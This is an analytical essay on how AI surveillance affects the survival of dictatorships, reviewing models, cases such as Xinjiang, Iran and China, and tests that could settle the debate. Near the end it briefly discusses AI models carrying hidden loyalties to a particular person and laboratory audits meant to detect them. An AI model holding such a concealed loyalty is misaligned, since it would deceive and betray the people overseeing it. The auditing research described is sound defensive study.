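In *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2020), the political scientist Xu Xu argues that a dictator's choice between repression and public spending depends on whether he can identify his opponents. Xu considers a dictator who faces a few radicals and many moderates, where a protest is dangerous only if both take part. If the dictator can't tell them apart, he does best to keep the moderates happy with benefits everyone gets, such as schools, clinics and pensions. If surveillance lets him find the radicals, it is cheaper to arrest them and spend less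 on everyone else.

Xu tested this with the Golden Shield, a police system that links identity records to hotels, internet cafés and ticket offices. If a petitioner on the police blacklist books a train to Beijing, the system alerts the local police. About 40 prefectures had finished the first phase by 2005 and about 280 finished later, so Xu could compare how their budgets changed. For the second phase, which added street cameras, Xu compared 660 pilot counties and districts with the rest, using records of 4,531 political detentions between 2006 and 2017. Surveillance led to more spending on police and courts, less on welfare and farming, and more arrests of activists.

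The early prefectures are known from police ministry awards for good work, so they may have been places where the police already had more influence. The results held when Xu adjusted for past repression and matched similar counties. But the average county had only about 1.5 detentions in twelve years and one had 256, so a few restive places could have a large effect on the results.

Xu limits the theory to stable dictatorships that don't live on oil or similar income. Within that limit, it rules out a regime that improves its surveillance and then arrests fewer activists while spending more on everyone. Under the theory, better information lets the police spare moderates, but officials in Xinjiang detained most of the people the platform flagged. Xu makes an exception for ideologically driven mass repression of ethnic or religious minorities, and points out that such regimes still use surveillance.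 The exception is reasonable, but it means the theory can't be tested where surveillance is heaviest.

The theory also suggests how a regime could become safer in ordinary years and weaker in a crisis. Moderates who have lost benefits have less reason to stay home when the whole country is angry, and the police can't arrest all of them. Xu did not test this.

### A ruler who cannot tell whether he is popular

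In *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?*, Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024) ask when the dilemma endangers a ruler. In their model, neither he nor the opposition knows whether he is popular, but both can see whether crowds cheer him. Crowds always cheer a popular ruler, and they cheer an unpopular one with probability *q*, which is higher in more repressive regimes because people are more afraid. The ruler can guarantee his survival by calling out the security forces in advance, at a cost that is lower in more repressive regimes because their forces are already on the payroll. If he doesn't, he falls if he is unpopular and the opposition challenges him.

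If *p* is the chance that he was popular to begin with, the chance that he is popular once the crowds have cheered is

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*)

Suppose *p* is 40 percent, and the opposition will challenge him if it thinks there is more than a 30 percent chance that he is unpopular. In a mild regime where *q* is 10 percent, cheers mean he is 87 percent likely to be popular, so the opposition stays at home. In a harsher regime where *q* is 50 percent, cheers mean he is only 57 percent likely to be popular, so the opposition will challenge him. If calling out the forces would take away half of what power is worth to him, he does better to hold them back and gamble on being popular, and he loses that gamble 43 percent of the time. In a very repressive regime where *q* is 90 percent, he learns almost nothing from cheers. But if calling out the forces takes away only a tenth of what power is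 worth to him, he always does it, and he survives.

The danger is therefore greatest in the middle. The model does not include AI, but AI could move a regime into or out of danger. If AI lowered the cost of calling out the forces in the harsher regime from half to three-tenths, the ruler would stop gambling and survive. If AI instead frightened people in the mild regime until *q* reached 50 percent, without lowering that cost, the opposition would stop believing the cheers and challenge its ruler.

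A ruler can also get out of this dilemma by holding an election he might lose and rigging it only to the point where a victory would still be convincing. In the harsher regime of the example, this raises his chance of survival from 57 to 82 percent. In an earlier version of the argument, Gehlbach and Luo (2022) found that the dilemma disappears if the ruler can adjust punishment to produce exactly as much self-censorship as he wants. AI might bring some rulers closer to this, though officials with arrest quotas would make it harder.

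The model rules out the overthrow of a very repressive ruler who was unprepared because he mistook public displays of support for real support. Romania's Ceaușescu appears to have been such a ruler. Gehlbach and colleagues treat him as a moderately repressive ruler who gambled and lost, but his regime was one of the harshest in Eastern Europe, and his fall seems to be the only reason to classify him as moderate. The model also assumes that the security forces always obey, but Ceaușescu's army eventually stopped obeying him.

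### The ruler's inner circle

None of these models includes the generals and ministers who remove most dictators. *When Algorithms Replace Parties* (Martínez Pérez, 2026) covers 65 autocracies between 2000 and 2023. It argues that dictators used to rely on parties and other institutions to find out who was disloyal, and that AI surveillance lets them find out directly. Members of the elite know the ruler is watching, so they talk to one another less and find it harder to bargain with him as a group. Regimes in the sample that adopted AI surveillance had smaller ruling coalitions, more united ruling parties and more personal rule.

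This rules out a general pattern in which AI surveillance spreads while ruling coalitions grow. The greater unity may not be real. Martínez Pérez expects frightened elites to falsify their preferences, and a party whose members were all pretending would look very united. Leaders may also adopt surveillance because they are already concentrating power. Still, the link between surveillance and personal rule fits Kaire's view that AI can make a leader less dependent on his old elite.

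### Comparing the cases

These theories and the earlier cases suggest six conditions that might decide whether AI helps a regime. The table shows how well each one fits the cases.

| AI helps a regime more if | Fits | Fails | Cannot tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| It can act on what it learns | Xinjiang: officials detained most people the platform flagged. Iran: cameras identified women without headscarves, but most went unpunished | Zero-COVID: officials enforced the rules on almost everyone, which caused protests | Censorship: reviewers might not keep up in a crisis |
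| Its elite is united | Iran: the regime survived an uprising and its ruler's death | China's purges: Xi removed most top generals without a known coup attempt | Wagner mutiny: it ended within a day |
| It faces known people, not strangers or crowds | Henan: red codes kept known bank customers from protesting. China in 2022 and Iran in 2026: cameras did not prevent mass protests | Chinese prefectures: police AI reduced ordinary unrest. Xinjiang: mass screening did not endanger the regime | China's purges: no sign of what part AI played |
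| It was already very repressive | Mobile internet: it lowered trust in government only where the internet was uncensored | China in 2022 and Iran in 2026: crowds came out anyway | Survival: China, Iran and Russia were all repressive before they had AI |
| Foreign spies can't reach its data | Iran: Israel used hacked cameras to help find Khamenei | Iran: the regime survived without him | China: its AI lags at hacking, with no known harm to its leaders |
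| Its enforcers obey, or it doesn't need them | Iran: soldiers and police fired, and the protests ended | Wagner mutiny: few units stopped the column, but the regime survived | Robot soldiers: no regime has replaced its army |

Iran's regime had a united elite, obedient soldiers and enough police to make tens of thousands of arrests, so we can't tell from its survival which of these conditions mattered. The evidence is strongest for the last condition, because the protests stopped soon after the shooting began.

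A condition is useful only if some outcome would count against it. Six conditions that can each be true or false make 64 combinations, far more than the number of cases, so someone who chose the conditions after seeing the outcomes could explain any outcome. For example, they could say that a regime with excellent surveillance fell because its elite was divided, or survived because its elite was united.

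### What each condition rules out

If the ability to act matters, a government with many cameras and few police should control dissent less well than one with plenty of both. Carrozza and colleagues come close to the opposite view. They think AI adds little in China, where neighborhood committees and local party officials already watched people, and gives more to aspiring autocrats, who can buy a surveillance system ready-made. But a government that buys cameras still needs police to make arrests. Tunisia scored near the top for digital repression, yet its regime was the first to fall in the Arab Spring.

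Gomes (2026), in *AI-tocracy dynamics*, considers a related ability, getting useful data out of society. In his simulations, a deeply autocratic country can have fast-improving AI if its surveillance works well. If surveillance works badly, deeper autocracy leads to a decline in AI and a poorer country. These results are about growth, not about who stays in power.

The condition about elites implies that a crowd cannot overthrow a regime whose army and police still obey it. Iran in January 2026 could have been a counterexample but was not. But observers have to judge whether the elite is united before they know the outcome, and purges and surveillance make this harder because everyone learns to sound loyal.

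The condition about threats implies that AI will not prevent a nationwide wave of protest as well as it prevents isolated protests. This has held up so far, mainly on evidence from China and Iran. Anastasopoulos and Lian say that identifying a known suspect and finding an unknown threat differ in kind, not just in degree. The base-rate arithmetic suggests a difference of degree, since a lower false-alarm rate would make it easier to pick out threats among strangers. But accurate identification is not enough to control a crowd, because the police can correctly name every person in a square and still have too few officers to clear it.

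Anastasopoulos and Lian's own theory, the calibration dilemma, is the most at risk of fitting any outcome, because they count both tightening controls and suddenly loosening them as evidence for it. It rules something out only if it means that a regime can't keep a low threshold for years without a damaging backlash. Xinjiang comes close to refuting this, because the authorities detained people on weak grounds for at least two years and kept control. The theory may still hold for surveillance of a regime's supporters.

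The condition about past repression is the hardest to judge. It implies that a mild dictatorship and a very harsh one would not get the same benefit from the same software, but none of the cases is a mild dictatorship that adopted advanced AI.

If foreign access matters, a camera network that a capable enemy can get into should not make a leader safer. Iran fits this prediction, but it doesn't show that such a network endangers the regime, since a committee or a son can replace the leader. The condition therefore belongs with the survival of leaders.

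If the condition about enforcers is right, surveillance alone cannot end a mass uprising after soldiers have refused to fire. None of the cases contradicts this, and Romania in 1989 supports it. The Wagner mutiny is a weaker objection than the table suggests, because Prigozhin turned back before anyone had to defend Moscow.

Time may be a seventh condition. In *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?*, Chen and Zhan argue that surveillance in China makes people follow everyday rules, but that the effect fades as people get used to being watched and reconsider the risk of breaking the rules. Carrozza and colleagues suspect that surveillance also erodes public trust, and they cite research linking lower trust to more protest. If they are right, the study of police AI purchases in Chinese prefectures from 2013 to 2019 may have measured the technology's effect when people feared it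 most. Where punishment is as harsh as in Xinjiang, people may never get used to surveillance.

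## Observations that would settle the disagreements

Almost any outcome can be made to fit these conditions afterwards, so each camp needs to state its predictions in advance. The survival or collapse of regimes that use AI is weak evidence unless there are a great many such regimes.

### The arithmetic of survival

Suppose a durable regime has a 1 percent chance of falling in any year and a brittle one has a 5 percent chance. Real rates vary even more. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014), in *New Data Set*, covered 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010 and found that monarchies had about a 2 percent chance of falling in any year and military regimes about 13 percent.

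Suppose a durable regime has a 1 percent chance of falling each year and a brittle one has a 5 percent chance. The durable regime then has a 90 percent chance of lasting ten years and the brittle one 60 percent, so ten years of survival is only about 1.5 times as likely for the durable one. Someone who began by thinking the two equally likely should, after those ten years, put the chance that the regime is durable at 60 percent. A regime would have to survive about 56 years before its survival was ten times as likely if it were durable as if it were brittle. For the same reason, the Chinese regime's survival could not refute Clinton's forecast about the internet.

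A regime's collapse is more informative than its survival. A durable regime has about a 10 percent chance of falling within ten years, against 40 percent for a brittle one, so if a regime fell, the chance that it had been brittle would rise from 50 to 81 percent.

Watching many regimes works better than watching one for longer. Out of 50 similar regimes, about 5 would fall in ten years if all were durable and about 20 if all were brittle. An observer who called them brittle if 12 or more fell, and durable otherwise, would be wrong less than 1% of the time in either case.

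But the effect of AI may be much smaller than the gap between 1 and 5 percent. Suppose AI cut a dictatorship's average yearly risk of collapse from the 3.8 percent that Frantz and colleagues measured to 3 percent. Over ten years, about 16 of fifty regimes without AI would fall, compared with about 13 of fifty with it. Chance could easily produce that difference. For the gap to be twice its standard error, the usual minimum for statistical significance, researchers would need about 4,100 years of regime life in each group. Geddes and colleagues' data set, which covers 65 years of history, has 4,587 in total. With about 60 dictatorships in the world, as in the later study, collecting enough data would take more than a century.

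### Which falls to count

The regimes being compared would also have to be similar. Gulf monarchies can afford the best surveillance, and military juntas in poor countries mostly can't. At the historical rates, about 18 percent of monarchies and 75 percent of military regimes would fall within ten years, so a comparison that ignored regime type would wrongly attribute that difference to surveillance. A comparison could also understate how much AI helps, because regimes often buy it when they feel threatened. Chinese police departments bought it after local unrest, and autocracies are especially likely to import Chinese facial recognition in years of unrest at home. The buyers may then fall more often than other regimes even if the technology helps them.

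Researchers also have to distinguish the fall of a leader from the fall of his regime. Geddes and colleagues found that about 45 percent of leadership changes between 1946 and 2010 ended a regime, and that more than half of the regimes that fell gave way to another autocracy. Counting every change of leader as the end of a regime would therefore make regimes seem to last about half as long as they do, while counting only transitions to democracy would make them seem to last twice as long. Either error is larger than the effect of AI in the example above.

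Wars add a further difficulty. Frantz and colleagues leave out regimes that a foreign invasion toppled, such as Iraq's in 2003. This makes sense in a study of repression and protest, but their count would miss a regime that a foreign army brought down by using hacked cameras, which is one way AI may endanger a regime.

Experts rate each country's digital repression for a whole year, so a rating can reflect changes that came after a regime collapsed. Tunisia's rating fell sharply in 2011, after protesters had toppled the regime. Anyone who compared ratings and collapses from the same year might conclude that weak digital repression had caused the collapse. Frantz and colleagues avoid this by using the previous year's rating.

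### Two observations for each crux

Since regimes fall so rarely, it is more practical to test the cruxes directly.

| Crux | What to watch | Durability camp expects | Brittleness camp expects | Earliest useful answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data quality | Forecasts of unrest from behavioral records | They catch outbreaks that surprised the capital | They catch only the usual trouble spots | Whenever the records leak |
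| Data quality | Current language models tested on posts from past crises | They do almost as well as in calm periods | They do much worse | Within a year |
| Insiders | Coups where rulers monitor their elites heavily | Fewer coups, and more plots caught early | As many coups, some led by the people doing the monitoring | About ten years |
| Insiders | Purges of newly promoted Chinese generals | Far fewer than among the last group | About as many | About 2030 |
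| Access to the best AI | How far Chinese models lag behind American ones | The lag stays steady or shrinks | The lag widens | One or two years |
| Access to the best AI | The lag if American companies make copying harder | Little change | It roughly doubles | A year or so after they succeed |
| Transformative AI | A regime that replaces its armed police with machines and then faces a crisis | It keeps control | Engineers, suppliers, hackers or the machines let it down | Not before such machines exist |
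| Transformative AI | Attempts to find loyalties hidden in AI models | Auditors find them | Auditors miss them as models improve | A few years |

Existing data could largely settle only the disagreement about access, because several institutes already measure the lag. The one about data quality is partly testable now. Evidence on insiders will take about a decade to accumulate, and the last disagreement can't be fully tested until transformative AI exists.

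### Forecasting unrest

A fair test of whether behavioral records can predict unrest would require a security ministry, or someone with its data, to train a model on past movements, calls and purchases and have it forecast unrest in each prefecture for the next quarter. Before the quarter began, the testers would also record where officials in the capital expected unrest, because predicting another strike in a city that has one every month proves little.

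Suppose the model marks 5 percent of prefectures each quarter, and 20 outbreaks over several years surprise the central government. A model with no skill would have marked about one of the 20 locations beforehand. If the model being tested marked ten, the durability camp would have very strong evidence, but two could easily be luck.

If the police act on the forecasts, a protest they prevent will look the same as a false alarm. To tell the two apart, the ministry would have to leave some forecasts unused, which a nervous government is unlikely to do. It could instead train a model on records up to October 2022 and test whether the model picks out the cities that protested that November. But the people building the model would already know which cities those were, and might unintentionally choose inputs that help the model find them.

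Outsiders can run the other test in the table without a company's cooperation. Yang found that one company's censorship model did worse in political crises, and the main objection was that the technology had moved on. Researchers could have human judges decide which posts from calm and turbulent periods a censor would want to delete, then test how well today's open-weight models identify them and publish the size of the effect. They would have to use posts written after the models' training ended, since a model may already have read about an older crisis.

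### List experiments on concealed opinion

It is hard to tell contentment from fear in an ordinary survey. In a list experiment, researchers show half the respondents three harmless statements and ask how many they agree with, but not which ones. The other half see the same three plus a sensitive one, such as a statement of support for Xi Jinping. If the first group agrees with 1.8 statements on average and the second with 2.45, about 65 percent of people agree with the sensitive one. A person's answer reveals their view of the sensitive statement only if they agree with all four statements or none.

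Hickel's *Support for government in China* collects the results of several of these experiments. One using data from 2013 found that the method lowered measured trust in the national government by only 4 percentage points. Later ones put trust in or support for national leaders and the central government at between 62 and 77 percent. Carter, Carter and Schick (2024) found 65 to 70 percent support for Xi, compared with more than 90 percent when they asked directly. In the list experiment, about 40 percent gave fear of repression as their reason for not protesting, but only 8 percent did when asked directly.

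Both camps can use these results. Support of around two-thirds would be high in most democracies, but the gap of 25 points or more means that many people are pretending. One survey can't show what AI is doing to the gap, but researchers could repeat it every year and compare heavily watched places with others. The brittleness camp would expect the gap to grow fastest where surveillance grew.

Such a comparison would need large samples. If each survey has 2,000 respondents and answers vary by about 0.9 statements from person to person, each survey's margin of error is about 8 points, so a change of less than 11 points between two surveys could be chance. A more serious problem is that people who think the government is watching their screens may not trust the list either. If surveillance became more frightening, they might hide their views there too, and the gap would shrink even as preference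 falsification got worse.

Other measures can help check whether fear distorts survey answers. *In Search of Self-Censorship* (2020) compares the rates of "don't know" answers and refusals on questions about the regime with the rates on less sensitive political questions. It also cites experiments in which Chinese respondents did not give more politically correct answers when told the survey was affiliated with the Communist Party, which suggests fear distorts some surveys less than one might expect. Repeated surveys should be possible for now. According to the China Leadership Monitor, researchers still conduct political surveys in China, although the climate has tightened under Xi.

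But in Kuran's model, a regime's survival depends on what people expect others to do as well as on private support. Mistaken expectations could protect an unpopular regime or endanger a popular one. For example, a regime with 40 percent support could be safe if everyone thought it had 90 percent. Surveys could ask respondents how many of their neighbors they think would join a protest. This may be safer to answer than a question about themselves, and it is closer to what decides whether a cascade starts.

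### What leaks can and cannot show

Much of the best evidence on Xinjiang came from leaks. Law describes a more recent leak, analyzed by the research group InterSecLab, about the surveillance and censorship technology that China exports. The technology uses AI to score internet users' behavior and flag suspicious users. Human analysts then review the alerts and adjust the system's sensitivity.

A log of how analysts adjust the software's sensitivity would be more valuable than another description of the software. If they keep raising it after each scare and lowering it after each wave of complaints, the calibration dilemma is real and serious. If they settle on one level and rarely change it, the brittleness camp has exaggerated the problem. Anastasopoulos and Lian mention another possible source of evidence. Since March 2022, large Chinese platforms have had to submit details and self-assessments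 of their recommendation algorithms to a national registry and keep them up to date. These filings were not designed to measure censorship, but a full set might show how often the platforms change their systems and after which events.

Leaked documents are a biased sample, because the people who risk leaking them have usually seen something terrible. Archives are biased toward regimes that have fallen. Historians can read those regimes' secret files, such as East Germany's opinion surveys, while the files of surviving regimes stay closed. Researchers who studied only opened archives would find many badly informed rulers and might wrongly conclude that bad information brings regimes down.

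### Coups, plots and purges

The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* lists 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies between 1945 and early 2026. Conspiracies make up 24 percent of these events. If AI monitoring catches plots before anyone acts, that share should rise among rulers who use it heavily, while the number of coups and attempts falls. But the share could mislead, because a government can invent a plot to justify a purge or keep quiet about a real one.

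The other well-known list comes from Powell and Thyne, who count illegal and overt attempts by the military or other state elites to remove the sitting executive. An attempt succeeds if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. Under that definition it is unclear whether Prigozhin's mutiny counts, since he held no office and said he did not want to overthrow anyone. Both camps would have to agree beforehand on whether such cases count.

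Successful coups are too rare for a quick answer. *The Military Junta Obsession* (سيد, 2026) reports about one a year worldwide in the decade before 2021, and at least ten successes and seven failures in the wave that began in 2020. Suppose a third of dictatorships monitored their elites heavily, and the monitoring made no difference. The chance that the next ten coups would all happen in the other two-thirds is under 2 percent, so that result would be good evidence that monitoring works. But most recent coups were in poor African states that are unlikely to have such systems, and those states would have had most of the coups anyway. A better test would compare each country with its own past, and military regimes only with one another. No public database records which rulers use AI to monitor their own generals, so someone would first have to build one from contracts and leaks.

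Tracking China's next generals would be a quicker but weaker test. Nearly all the officers Xi promoted to the top rank from 2020 onwards appear to have come under investigation. If software can now vet officers well, far fewer of their replacements should be investigated within five years. But a drop could also mean that Xi feels safer, or that no one still dares to accuse anyone.

### How to read a change in the lag

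Estimates of the Chinese lag made within a few months of one another in 2026 ranged from about four to eight months. A change of one or two months therefore means little, but a lag of more than a year on private tests, confirmed by two institutes, would be a real change.

It still would not show that dictatorship was the cause, because American chip restrictions could widen the lag by themselves. A better test would compare the United Arab Emirates, which can buy advanced American chips, with democracies that have similar money and computing power. If the Emirates kept up with them for several years, closed politics would seem not to hold a country back much. The comparison would be rough, since the country is small and hires many foreign researchers.

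### Security budgets

China's spending on domestic security doesn't fit either camp's prediction well. The durability camp should expect AI to make control cheaper, and the brittleness camp should expect rulers to spend more and more to contain hidden anger. Official internal security spending rose from 711 billion yuan in 2012 to 1.44 trillion in 2022, but its share of all government spending barely changed, from 5.6 to 5.5 percent. Law writes that it remains unclear whether AI has significantly reduced the cost of maintaining stability.

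The figures are also easy to misread. Report.az's *China sharply increases military spending* gives a public security budget of 258 billion yuan for 2026, up 5.9 percent. That is less than a fifth of what China spent on public security in 2022. CSIS's *Making Sense of China's Government Budget* explains that the annual budget report breaks down such spending only for the central government, while local governments pay for most of it. The official total also leaves out the Ministry of State Security.

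A large drop in spending on armed police can result from a reorganization rather than from machines replacing them. Official spending on China's People's Armed Police, the force that handles riots, fell from 206 billion yuan in 2018 to 124 billion in 2019, probably because the government had just moved the force's border guards and firefighters to other ministries.

Spending also rises with the size of the threat. *Rethinking China's Coercive Capacity* (2017) disputes the common view that a growing security budget proves the party has strong control, and argues that researchers must also consider how the money is spent and what problems it must address. The number of police officers per protest would be a better measure than the budget, though undercounting protests would distort it. Police hiring fell in the Chinese prefectures that bought AI, which is weak evidence that AI makes dictatorships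 durable. The evidence would be stronger if those prefectures also kept order in a crisis with fewer officers.

### Machines in a crisis

Jie (Jason) Lian's *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* (2026) is about rulers' dependence on people who will use force for them. A regime that replaced those people with machines and then put down an uprising would seem to prove right those who think AI will make dictatorships durable.

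How much a regime's victory with robotic police would show depends on what human police would have done. If humans had a 90 percent chance of obeying and the machines had a 99 percent chance, success would be only 1.1 times as likely with the machines, so one victory would be almost no evidence that they were better. Iran's forces fired on protesters in January 2026 without robots. The evidence would be much stronger if a regime lost its soldiers, as Romania's did in 1989, and kept control with machines alone. A single defeat would be easier to interpret than a single victory, provided investigators could find out who or what had failed.

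An earlier sign would be whether rulers cut their armed police after buying robots. A ruler who trusts his robots has a reason to cut the force, since every armed man is a possible traitor. If several regimes buy many robots but keep all their men, their rulers probably doubt that the robots will obey.

Researchers can already study part of the problem in a laboratory, where one team hides a loyalty to a particular person in an AI model and another tries to find it without knowing who the person is. If auditors keep finding such loyalties as the models improve, rulers will have a way to check their machines. If the auditors begin to fail, a ruler who buys an army of robots will be no surer of its loyalty than of his generals'. A dictator's own auditors may do worse, because they must also be willing to tell him what they find.

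Rapid progress in AI makes these disagreements harder to settle. In *How AI surveillance threatens democracy everywhere* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024), Feldstein said that security agencies often fail to share data, which obscures how well their AI performs, and that innovation is too fast for easy statistical assessment. Ten years of data on coups would span several generations of software.

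Tests on today's models can provide evidence about transformative AI if researchers repeat them on each new generation. If one model missed 40 percent of sensitive posts in a crisis, its successor missed 20 percent and the next missed 10, that would suggest that greater capability removes the weakness. If each new model did better in ordinary weeks but still missed 40 percent in a crisis, the weakness would probably come from what people are afraid to write, and a far more capable model might share it.
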